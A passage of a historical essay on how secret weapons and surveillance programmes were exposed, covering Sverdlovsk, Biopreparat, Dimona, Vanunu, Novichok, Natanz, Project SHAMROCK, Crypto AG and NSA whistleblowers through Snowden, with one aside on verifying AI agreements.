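Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned the following year. The hospital records were missing, so the team used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families, along with gravestones, household interviews and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. The team worked out where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Six villages where livestock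 had died lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Army reserve classes and wind records indicate that the date of the release was Monday 2 April. Five victims lived and worked outside the affected strip but had attended reserve classes at a base inside it, and the classes began that day. Airport records show that a northerly wind blew along the strip for most of the day and hardly ever again that month.

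This is very good evidence of where the spores came from and when they escaped, but it does not show what the laboratory was doing with them. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That seems much too high. In a ceramics workshop in the path of the cloud, about 2 per cent of the workforce fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant about 24,000 cases.

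### Biopreparat's defectors

By then, Western governments had known for some time that Compound 19 was a small part of a much larger Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and said the programme was ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

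Ten years of arguing about Sverdlovsk had not led anyone to the same conclusion, although American officials had been right about the accident from the start. The accident was little guide to the size of the programme, and Meselson's team estimated that the spores released could have weighed as little as a few milligrams and no more than about a gram. Officials at Compound 19 said in the early 1990s that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979. The 1972 treaty permits defensive research, and vaccine researchers need live anthrax, so even someone who was sure about the leak could believe that the laboratory was legal.

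The treaty also had no inspectors, so nobody could demand to see inside a Biopreparat plant, and a visitor who did get in would have found equipment with a civilian use. Washington had lost some credibility too. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of using a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", and Meselson helped to show that the samples were pollen-filled bee droppings. Scientists who had seen that accusation discredited had some reason to be wary of another accusation from Washington, even though it was correct.

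Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government, and most people first heard of the programme in the early 1990s. For two or three years, the British and American governments knew much more about it than the Soviet public did, although the plants were in Soviet cities.

It is hard to say whether the two men were spies or whistleblowers. They gave secrets to foreign powers, but they also reported a serious treaty violation to Britain and the United States, which had both helped to sponsor the treaty. Both men had been senior enough to know how the parts of the programme fitted together. Pasechnik lived in Britain until his death in 2001, while Alibek made a new career in America as an expert on biological weapons.

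### Dimona and its inspectors

Israel hid nuclear weapons work underground, beneath a site that inspectors visited. In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, its first prime minister, began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons and gave the job to Shimon Peres, a 32-year-old defence official. Peres decided that Israel needed a foreign supplier and found one in France. In October 1957 the two countries agreed that France would build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. The Federation of American Scientists says that France also agreed to supply a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, but that this part of the deal was never written down.

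Israel hid both its reactor and the six-storey underground plant for extracting plutonium. It could explain a reactor as research, but the plant was much harder to explain, and Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it a secret within a secret. Israel was hiding both mainly from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and might have pressed France to cancel the deal. In *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), the same historians argue that the project might not have survived if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier.

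Washington had several chances to discover Israel's Dimona reactor early. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat. US intelligence assumed he meant a small research reactor that America was supplying, and the State Department filed the report under research and development instead of nuclear energy. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American counterpart that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which a reactor like Dimona's needs. A memo about the sale got lost in the middle levels of the bureaucracy until December 1960.

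The discovery came from small talk in July 1960, when an employee of an American company told diplomats in Tel Aviv that, according to an Israeli oil executive, French workers were building a reactor near Beersheba. The news took weeks to reach nuclear experts in Washington. They sent back a list of questions marked as a routine priority, and an official at the French atomic energy commission flatly denied any involvement.

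That September the American ambassador flew past the site in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli treasury official showing the party around, said it was a textile plant. There was a real one near Dimona. When the Americans later asked him about this answer, he said, "that was our story at the time", which sounds like an agreed cover story. In 2015, at 87, he told Avner Cohen and William Burr that he had made it up on the spot.

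By December 1960 the embassy's military attachés had photographs that clearly showed the reactor's dome. A secret American report dated 2 December stated that the project included a plutonium separation plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes it as the only known US intelligence report to state this correctly and without hedging. A more widely used estimate six days later called plutonium for weapons "at least one major purpose" of the site but did not settle whether the project included a separation plant. For most of the decade, American analysts assumed Israel had not yet decided whether to build one. Burr and Cohen cannot explain why the finding disappeared, but they suggest that very few people may have been allowed to see it.

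The story reached the press the same month. Ben-Gurion complained to the ambassador, "Why in [the] States is everything being told [to] everybody?", and then told the Israeli parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. The reactor's existence had stayed secret for about three years, and Israel now had to hide its purpose with a new cover story that visitors would believe.

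American teams visited Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. Seven of those visits came after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular inspections in 1963. The staff spent weeks preparing for each visit, hiding the separation plant and camouflaging other parts of the site so that the reactor looked like the centre of a training and research programme. Israel also limited the length of the visits. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, it allowed the inspectors only one day in January 1965, although they had asked for two.

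When the inspectors asked about plutonium in 1965, Dimona's director told them that Israel would probably send its used fuel back to France for processing. The inspectors found no sign of a plant for separating plutonium and warned that Israel could install one within 12 to 18 months, but Israel finished the plant that year. In 1966 they conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the last visit, and advised US intelligence to watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

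In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that Israeli sources said a plutonium separation plant at Dimona was finished or nearly finished. A team of inspectors visited six weeks later and stated categorically that there was no such plant there. Nobody knows whether the inspectors had seen the report. About a month after the visit, as the Six-Day War approached, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices, using plutonium from Dimona. This did not become public until 2017.

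Some Americans were not fooled. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* names Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy, as one of them. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Israel privately in January 1965 and told American diplomats he was convinced that a weapons programme was already under way. Kissinger had no special access to the reactor and seems to have judged from what Israelis told him. Israeli scientists had struck him as very certain that the weapons were necessary and that they knew how to make them. The inspectors had more expertise and better access to the buildings, but their hosts chose what they saw.

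The inspections may even have helped Israel. Each visit gave American officials a written finding that there was no evidence of weapons work, when otherwise they would have had only their suspicions. In 1969 President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, secretly agreed that the United States would tolerate an Israeli arsenal as long as it stayed undeclared, which gave the American government its own reason to keep the subject quiet.

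### Mordechai Vanunu

The public learned how large Israel's nuclear arsenal was from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who worked for nearly ten years in Machon 2, the underground building at Dimona that contained the separation plant. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he said Dimona had 2,700 employees, though far fewer would have known what he knew. He had opposed the 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for the rights of Arab Israelis. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that Dimona's security office questioned him three times during 1984. He kept his job, and in September 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs.

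Accounts of Vanunu's departure from Dimona differ. Hall says Vanunu was laid off early in 1985, got his job back with his union's help, and resigned in October 1985. Hounam (1986), in *Revealed*, the *Sunday Times* article that published Vanunu's evidence, says Dimona laid him off with 180 others in November 1985 to cut costs. An employer might prefer the second version, since a laid-off employee is easier to dismiss as resentful than one who resigned. But the value of Vanunu's photographs as evidence doesn't depend on his motives, and the newspaper had experts check them.

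Sunday Times reporters questioned Vanunu for four weeks and showed his evidence to several nuclear scientists, including Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, and Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. Barnaby interviewed Vanunu to look for mistakes. He found that the flow rates Vanunu described for the plant matched the plutonium output he reported, about 40 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. From this the scientists calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Taylor said there should no longer be any doubt that Israel was a nuclear power. Hall notes that informed circles in Britain and America already knew this information. That is probably true of the programme's existence, but its scale surprised the experts the paper consulted.

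Before the article appeared, a woman calling herself Cindy and posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to travel from London to Rome, where agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, drugged and abducted him on 30 September 1986. He was on a cargo ship to Israel when the *Sunday Times* published on 5 October. Israel did not acknowledge holding him until 9 November. He told the press about his capture by writing on his palm and pressing his hand against the window of a van for photographers outside the court.

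Mordechai Vanunu stood trial behind closed doors for treason and aggravated espionage, and in March 1988 the court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He said he had acted out of conscience to start a public debate. Amnesty International's *Mordechai Vanunu* (1991) reports that he was not allowed to tell the judges how he had been abducted. He spent 11 years in solitary confinement because, officials said, other prisoners might attack him and he might reveal more secrets, including the abduction.

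Amnesty International took no position on whether Vanunu had been right to speak, and it accepted that a state may protect classified information. It objected to his isolation in prison, which it considered cruel, inhuman or degrading, and noted that Israel did not isolate some other prisoners convicted of espionage. This seems the strongest criticism of his treatment because it does not depend on one's view of nuclear weapons or leaking. The restrictions that followed are also hard to justify. When Vanunu left prison in April 2004, Israel barred him from going abroad or speaking to foreigners without permission. In 2010 he went back to prison for three months for breaking these rules. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to lift the restrictions on the grounds that he would probably publish what he knew, which by then was more than thirty years old. He wrote in July 2024 that the authorities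 had renewed them for another year.

Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

### Novichok

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist with 26 years in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, was responsible for keeping foreigners from finding out about it. The Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich* records that he headed a department for countering foreign technical intelligence. From the 1970s Soviet chemists had developed a new family of nerve agents called Novichok, or "newcomer". Some were binary weapons, whose two less toxic ingredients mix on the way to the target. Mirzayanov said they could be made from common agricultural chemicals that inspectors under a future chemical weapons treaty would not check.

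Mirzayanov went public in stages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons* dates his first allegation to October 1991. His institute dismissed him for his political activity, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*. In September 1992, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in *Moscow News*. Less than two weeks earlier, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing chemical weapons.

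The security service arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him for 11 days. The case against him was flawed because chemical weapons were not on the official list of state secrets, as David Wise explained in a *New York Times* article later reprinted in the Congressional Record (Moynihan (1994), in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*). Wise presumed that the government had left them off to avoid revealing that it had any. The prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, added them to the list retroactively in March 1993. His decree was itself secret, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), an article about Russia's dissident scientists.

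A closed trial began in January 1994. Mirzayanov refused to take part because the Russian constitution forbids prosecutions under secret laws, and he went back to jail until 22 February. He spent about 40 days in prison altogether. On 11 March the prosecutor general dropped the charges. *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) describes the case as an irritant in relations with the United States, which had protested, and reports that President Yeltsin was eager to be rid of it. *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* (The Moscow Times) reports that a court later overturned an award to him. He has lived in the United States since 1996.

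Russia may not have broken any law. The Independent judged at the time that the research would not violate international agreements, though it would contradict pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin. The Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet come into force. According to the NZ Herald, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, Yeltsin's adviser on chemical and biological disarmament, told a reporter, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules". Mirzayanov would still count as a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, which does not require a broken law. He told Wise that he had come to see himself as "engaged in a criminal enterprise".

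In 2018, after Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury, the Russian Foreign Ministry said several times that Novichok did not exist, Proekt reports. But in 1992 the state had charged Mirzayanov with revealing a secret, which it could hardly have done if he had invented it. The prosecution was therefore some of the best evidence that he was telling the truth. *The chemical weapons coverup*, an opinion piece, accuses Washington of also playing down Novichok because the facts were inconvenient for its policy. It relies on a leaked Pentagon report. The report's fairly low classification suggests that it contained no sensitive sources, but does not establish why officials kept it quiet.

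Mirzayanov denied giving away any formulas, and he did not need them to give his warning. He revealed that the programme existed and what it was for, but withheld its methods at least until 2008, when he published chemical structures in a memoir.

### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite photographs of Natanz and identified it as a plant for enriching uranium, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for bombs. The photographs showed large halls under construction underground. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's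 nuclear inspectorate, visited in February 2003.

Construction had begun only about two years before the press conference. Iran argued that it had hidden nothing it was obliged to declare, because the rules it was then under required design information only six months before nuclear material arrived. This argument was reasonable for the building but not for the earlier work, in which Iran had tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with undeclared uranium at the workshop of the Kalaye Electric company. Iran admitted this in October 2003.

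It is still disputed who found Natanz first. The opposition group credits its own network inside Iran. According to other accounts, American intelligence was already watching the site, or Israeli intelligence gave the group the information to make it public while hiding its source. The group denies that it got the information from Israel. The first two accounts could both be true, since intelligence agencies often know about a site for some time before it is made public. If the group had an informant inside the programme, nobody has publicly identified that person, and what happened to them is not publicly known.

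### Defectors, accidents and photographs

How long these programmes stayed secret varies widely, depending on who they were hidden from and which part of the secret one counts. The dates for Novichok and Natanz are approximate.

| Secret | Cover story | Hidden from foreign intelligence | Hidden from the public | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat's scale | Vaccines and medicines | 1974 to 1989 | 1974 to early 1990s | Two defectors |
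| Dimona's reactor | A textile plant | 1957 to 1960 | 1957 to 1960 | Conversation, photographs, press reports |
| Dimona's arsenal | Peaceful research | Into the late 1960s | Until 1986 | A technician |
| Novichok | Chemical weapons work had stopped | Unclear | 1970s to 1991–92 | A chemist |
| Natanz | A front company | Disputed | About 2000 to 2002 | An exile group, then satellite photographs |

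Buildings were the hardest thing to hide. Dimona's reactor and the plant at Natanz came to light within about three years of the decision or the start of construction, because a large site has suppliers, foreign workers and a roof. But a photograph of a dome does not show what the reactor is for, and people on the ground can prepare an answer. It helps to know what to look for as well. The satellite pictures of Natanz meant much more after somebody had said where to point the camera. Novichok needed no large or unusual site, and there an insider was probably the only way to learn what was going on. (Anyone who hopes to verify an agreement on AI will have to ask which of these a large AI project resembles more.)

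The world heard of the Sverdlovsk accident within a year, but proving its cause took until 1994 because the people responsible controlled the city and took away the hospital records. Meselson's team proved the cause with evidence that the KGB had overlooked or could not remove, such as graves, sheep deaths and the weather.

Defectors can explain a programme's purpose and scale, which are hard to learn from an accident or a photograph. But a single defector may be mistaken, or may exaggerate to please his hosts, which is one reason it mattered that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's account. A defector also gives the secret to a government, which then decides whether to tell the public. Vanunu and Mirzayanov went to newspapers instead, so the public heard at once, but they were the two who went to prison. Pasechnik and Alibek had foreign governments to protect them. Vanunu had also left his country,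 but he had only a newspaper to protect him.

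## Secret surveillance programmes, 1945 to 2020

Surveillance is much less visible than a weapons programme, which needs plants and test sites that somebody may notice. It copies messages without stopping them, so the senders have no reason to suspect anything. But the state often needs help from private companies, and some of their staff then learn part of the secret.

### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American telegraph companies had to show their international telegrams to military censors. Censorship ended with the war, but the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages, so in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the companies for copies. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from a Senate investigation chaired by Frank Church, reconstructs the talks from Army memoranda.

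ITT refused. Western Union agreed, so the two men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in, and RCA was willing too, provided the attorney general approved. The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part, since the Communications Act of 1934 forbade telegraph staff to disclose messages. The executives also worried that the telegraph workers' union might find out and report them.

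The committee found no record that the attorney general approved, but the copying began within weeks. In December 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, promised ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office tried to have the law changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but the vote was not unanimous, and the Defense Department dropped the amendment rather than have it debated on the Senate floor. The companies asked for assurances again in 1949. They apparently never asked after that, although the programme ran for another 26 years.

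Few people knew enough about SHAMROCK to expose it. According to an Army letter of 1946, two or three people at each of two companies did. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the programme when the agency was created in 1952. Many NSA employees had heard of SHAMROCK, but a single manager ran it from day to day, and only two people held that job in 23 years. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about it.

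People who knew a little about the arrangement did not press for details. Company officials inherited it and assumed that someone had checked it. Staff in the Washington offices of RCA and ITT thought they were helping the FBI. In 1968 a Western Union vice president found the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room, and the company asked the courier what it was for. He said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know. The company kept supplying some messages until 1972. According to the Church Committee (1975), the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, so later executives had no record of the terms to check.

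Meanwhile the programme expanded from foreign governments' cables to Americans' private messages without any new decision by the companies, which never learned of the change. At first the NSA sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand to find foreign messages, and the volume probably made it impossible to select telegrams by their content. In the early 1960s RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, which a computer could search. The agency could then pick out telegrams by name, and it had a watch list of American citizens, including opponents of the Vietnam War and civil rights activists. In the programme's last few years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

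### How the Senate found it

No one at the NSA or the companies exposed SHAMROCK. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls investigating the agency for the Church Committee at 30, with one colleague and no organisation chart. They found retired NSA employees who were happy to talk, but the worst abuses they could report were unfairly assigned parking spaces and some faked timesheets. The agency's work was so well compartmentalised that even willing sources couldn't help unless they happened to know about SHAMROCK.

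The break came from another agency's files. To save its couriers a daily trip, the NSA had asked the CIA in 1966 for a place in Manhattan to copy the tapes, and the CIA had rented an office under the guise of a television tape-processing company. The CIA pulled out in 1973 because its general counsel was uneasy about any operation inside the United States. In May 1975 the committee received some 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of possible abuses, and one of them mentioned the office. (The US Department of Defense's *Time of Investigations Part 1*, an internal NSA history, holds that references to SHAMROCK were what led the committee to look at the NSA at all. Snider remembers that he had already been struggling with the NSA for weeks by then.)

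The NSA did not answer Snider's questions for weeks, then offered to brief only two senators. It changed its mind after newspapers printed parts of the story that summer. Snider thinks the committee's own staff leaked it. An NSA official told him that nobody looked at the Americans' telegrams. But Tordella, whom he visited at home on a Sunday in September, acknowledged that the agency had selected some Americans' messages by name.

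By then the secretary of defense had ended the programme, on 15 May 1975, because, according to the NSA, it no longer produced much intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. President Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish, and the attorney general made the same appeal in person. The committee voted to publish anyway, and on 6 November Church read out the report, including the companies' names. Customers later sued the companies. The Army memoranda about the 1945 talks turned up only in March 1976, in a file that the NSA said a junior employee had been holding.

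SHAMROCK had lasted almost thirty years in peacetime, in a country with a free press. Congress responded in 1978 by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires a warrant from a special court for most intelligence wiretapping inside the United States.

### Crypto AG

For decades, more than 120 countries protected their messages with cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, without knowing that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a *Washington Post* investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF, drew on a leaked CIA history of the operation and a parallel German one. Both histories come from the people who ran the operation and were proud of it.

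The arrangement began with the friendship between Boris Hagelin, the firm's founder, and William Friedman, America's leading codebreaker. Hagelin had made his fortune selling the US Army a portable cipher machine during the war. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. In 1970, when Hagelin was nearly 80, the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names.

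The machines' weakness lay in how they encrypted messages, not in a secret switch. A cipher machine of this kind generates a long stream of characters that looks random and combines it with the message. The recipient's machine generates the same stream and removes it. If the stream repeats, an analyst can compare the parts of the traffic that share it, much as American codebreakers had exploited the duplicated Soviet pads in Venona. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that an electronic circuit could produce a stream that appeared random and endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto began to sell a machine whose workings the NSA had designed completely. The company made a secure version of each product for friendly governments and a weakened one for the rest.

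The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could then read them in seconds when it might otherwise have needed months. At times in the 1980s, messages encrypted on Crypto machines made up about 40 per cent of all the foreign government messages the agency decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company had links to the West.

### The engineers who noticed

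Crypto's engineers, unlike its customers, had a good way to test what the company sold. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, which reprints the *Post* investigation at length, describes what happened to several of these engineers.

Peter Frutiger had long suspected that the firm was working with German intelligence. He made several trips to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints, and apparently repaired the machines there without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and the chief executive fired him. The CIA was furious, because it would rather have kept him on the payroll to keep him quiet.

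The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, tested the products and found they could break one cipher by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. Caflisch then designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to break the cipher. The company had built fifty machines with her design before managers noticed. They sold those fifty to banks and put the earlier, weaker algorithm back in the rest.

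To calm the engineers, the chief executive told a few of them that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government imposed some limits. This was partly true, and it seems to have satisfied them. The owners also wanted someone in the company whom the engineers would not dare to contradict. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as scientific adviser. He met NSA and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought back new designs. By then the owners required any weakness to pass the usual statistical tests and to look like an ordinary mistake if anyone found it.

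Both engineers stayed at Crypto for years despite their suspicions. Caflisch left in 1995, partly because of her doubts, and has wondered since whether she should have left sooner. Spörndli stayed for 16 years and told himself that it might be better if "the good guys" knew what dictators were planning. He now calls that a cheap excuse. He left in 1994 and spoke about the rigged machines under his own name in a *Baltimore Sun* series the next year. But neither engineer knew who owned the company, which limited what they could have proved to a newspaper.

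In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, and held him for nine months, questioning him about machines he believed to be secure. The BND secretly supplied the $1 million that bought his release, and the company dismissed him soon after he came home. He began telling Swiss journalists about his suspicions, and in 1994 he appeared on a Swiss television programme that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was hidden.

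The Swiss police investigated, but had to stop without establishing who owned Crypto. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in autumn 1993 that Crypto was foreign-owned and sold weak machines. The service told neither its minister nor the delegation, and used the knowledge to read other countries' messages. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English summary with page references, only the head of the service, his successors and at most two other employees knew.

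At least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled their contracts after the publicity. Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once. The affair frightened the BND, which sold its share to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. The CIA kept the company going until 2018. A 1995 *Baltimore Sun* series had also described NSA officials visiting the company, so Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), by a cryptographer, said of the weakened machines, "It's not new news." The February 2020 documents added proof of ownership. The Swiss delegation judged the CIA history authentic, though careless about Swiss details, and Swissinfo reports that a former German chancellery minister confirmed the operation in full. Most of the governments that had bought the machines did not comment.

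Rumours of Crypto's secret were public for about 25 years before it was confirmed. They damaged the operation, but much less than one might expect. In 1994 a chief executive who knew the truth went on television to deny them, and according to the CIA history he may have saved the programme.

### Inside the NSA after 11 September 2001

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the warrants that the 1978 act required. The agency also began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls and internet traffic in bulk. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what people said.

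Three experienced NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, retired that same month. They had helped to build ThinThread, a fairly cheap system for analysing communications that kept Americans' identities encrypted unless a court approved revealing them. The agency had rejected it in favour of Trailblazer, a much larger project run by contractors. Binney came to believe that the agency was using part of ThinThread, without its privacy protections, on Americans.

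Diane Roark, who oversaw the NSA as a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee, heard about the new surveillance from people inside the agency. She took her objections to senior committee staff and to the NSA's director, and by her account they told her to drop the matter. In September 2002 she, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis filed a complaint with the Pentagon's inspector general about waste on Trailblazer, not the legality of the surveillance. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, didn't sign the complaint but became an important witness for the investigators. He had separately told the agency's lawyers that he thought the surveillance was illegal, and he says they assured him that the White House had approved it.

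The inspector general finished a report in December 2004 that supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, but it was classified, and the public saw only a heavily redacted version, years later. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion. The objections to the surveillance led to no changes. Drake began writing to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter, who published articles about the agency's failed projects. He has always said that he gave her nothing classified.

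One internal protest did have an effect. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of the programme as legal, and he and other senior officials prepared to resign. Bush then changed the programme. Comey had an advantage that Drake lacked, because the White House wanted his signature. The public heard nothing about the dispute at the time.

### Tamm, Klein and Snowden

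Thomas Tamm was a Justice Department lawyer who worked on surveillance warrants. He noticed that some cases bypassed the normal procedure and asked about it. He says a colleague told him that it was probably illegal. In the spring of 2004 he called the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a Washington underground station.

Two reporters at the paper, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had the story from several sources before the presidential election that November. Officials told their editors that publication would help terrorists, and the paper held the story for about a year. It published on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to put the material in a book. Bush acknowledged the interception of international calls the next day, but not the bulk collection of records.

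The story persuaded Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, to come forward. He had worked in a San Francisco office where the company had installed optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. The splitters sent a copy of the internet traffic passing through the building to a locked room, 641A, where only people cleared by the NSA could work. The *Los Angeles Times* was the first to examine Klein's wiring diagrams, but it printed nothing. Its editor later said that the paper could not work out what they showed, and denied that official pressure had decided the matter. In January 2006 Klein took the diagrams to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which used them in a lawsuit against AT&T.

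Klein knew where the cables went but not what the NSA did with the traffic. Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor in Hawaii, had documents that explained it. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong and gave a very large number of files to journalists. On 5 June the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Articles on other programmes followed, including one on PRISM, under which the NSA obtained communications from internet companies. By then the NSA had been collecting telephone records in bulk for almost twelve years. *USA Today* had described the programme in 2006, but the government had never confirmed it.

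What happened to these people depended only loosely on what they had disclosed.

| Person | Told | Home search | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Binney | Inspector general | July 2007 | None | Lost his clearance |
| Kirk Wiebe | Inspector general | July 2007 | None | Lost his clearance |
| Ed Loomis | Inspector general | July 2007 | None | Lost his clearance |
| Diane Roark | Congress, inspector general | July 2007 | None | Sued to recover seized papers |
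| Thomas Drake | NSA lawyers, inspector general, a reporter | November 2007 | Ten felony counts, 2010 | Pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, 2011 |
| Thomas Tamm | A reporter | August 2007 | None | Inquiry dropped by 2011; professional censure, 2016 |
| Mark Klein | Journalists, a civil liberties group | None | None | Testified for the lawsuit |
| Edward Snowden | Journalists | He had left the country | Three felony counts, 2013 | In Russia; a citizen there since 2022 |

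Armed FBI agents looking for the *New York Times*'s sources searched the homes of the four who had complained to the inspector general. None of the four was a source. Binney says an agent pointed a gun at him as he came out of the shower.

Drake faced up to 35 years in prison. Five of the counts were under the Espionage Act, for keeping documents at home, not for giving them to anyone. A former head of the government's classification office was ready to testify that one of the documents should never have been classified. The case collapsed days before the trial in June 2011, and Drake admitted only to exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and criticised the government for taking years over the case. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop.

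### Should Snowden have reported it internally?

President Obama was partly right when he said in August 2013 that Snowden had other ways to raise his concerns. Obama pointed to an order he had signed the previous year to protect intelligence employees who report wrongdoing. Snowden's defenders are also partly right when they answer that Drake used official channels and the government ruined him.

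Obama's order protected contractors like Snowden much less than employees, and Congress did not clearly protect contractors by statute until 2018. A complaint would probably have achieved nothing anyway. Surveillance court judges had repeatedly approved the collection of telephone records, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. An inspector general would very likely have said it was legal. George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that he could have explained to Snowden what Snowden had misunderstood.

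Telling Congress would have been no better, because the members who objected could not reveal what they knew. Senator Ron Wyden had warned since 2011 that the government was interpreting the law in a way that would shock people. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was false, but classification rules prevented him from saying so.

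There is little evidence that Snowden tried to raise his concerns internally. He says he took them to more than ten colleagues and officials. The NSA has released one email from him to its lawyers, from April 2013, in which he asked whether a presidential order could override a statute but did not complain about any programme. Further documents released in 2016 showed somewhat more contact than the agency had first admitted, but no written complaint.

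Drake's case does not fully support the argument of Snowden's defenders either. Investigators reached him through a leak inquiry and his contacts with a reporter, and the government did not charge him for complaining to the inspector general. But the complaint does seem to have put the others under suspicion. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there helped to identify Drake to prosecutors and that the office improperly destroyed documents relevant to his defence. If that is true, complaining to the inspector general was itself unsafe. Even without Crane's allegation, an NSA employee who looked at the raids of 2007 could reasonably have decided not to file a complaint.

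The strongest objection to Snowden is that he took too much. The failure of internal channels can justify disclosing the collection of Americans' telephone records, which the public could learn about in no other way. That argument is much harder to extend to files on ordinary espionage against foreign governments, and the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden replies that he let journalists choose what the public needed to see, and they published only a small part. Their selection limited the damage from publication, but he had to trust that nobody else would get hold of the unpublished files.

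### Why motive is no defence

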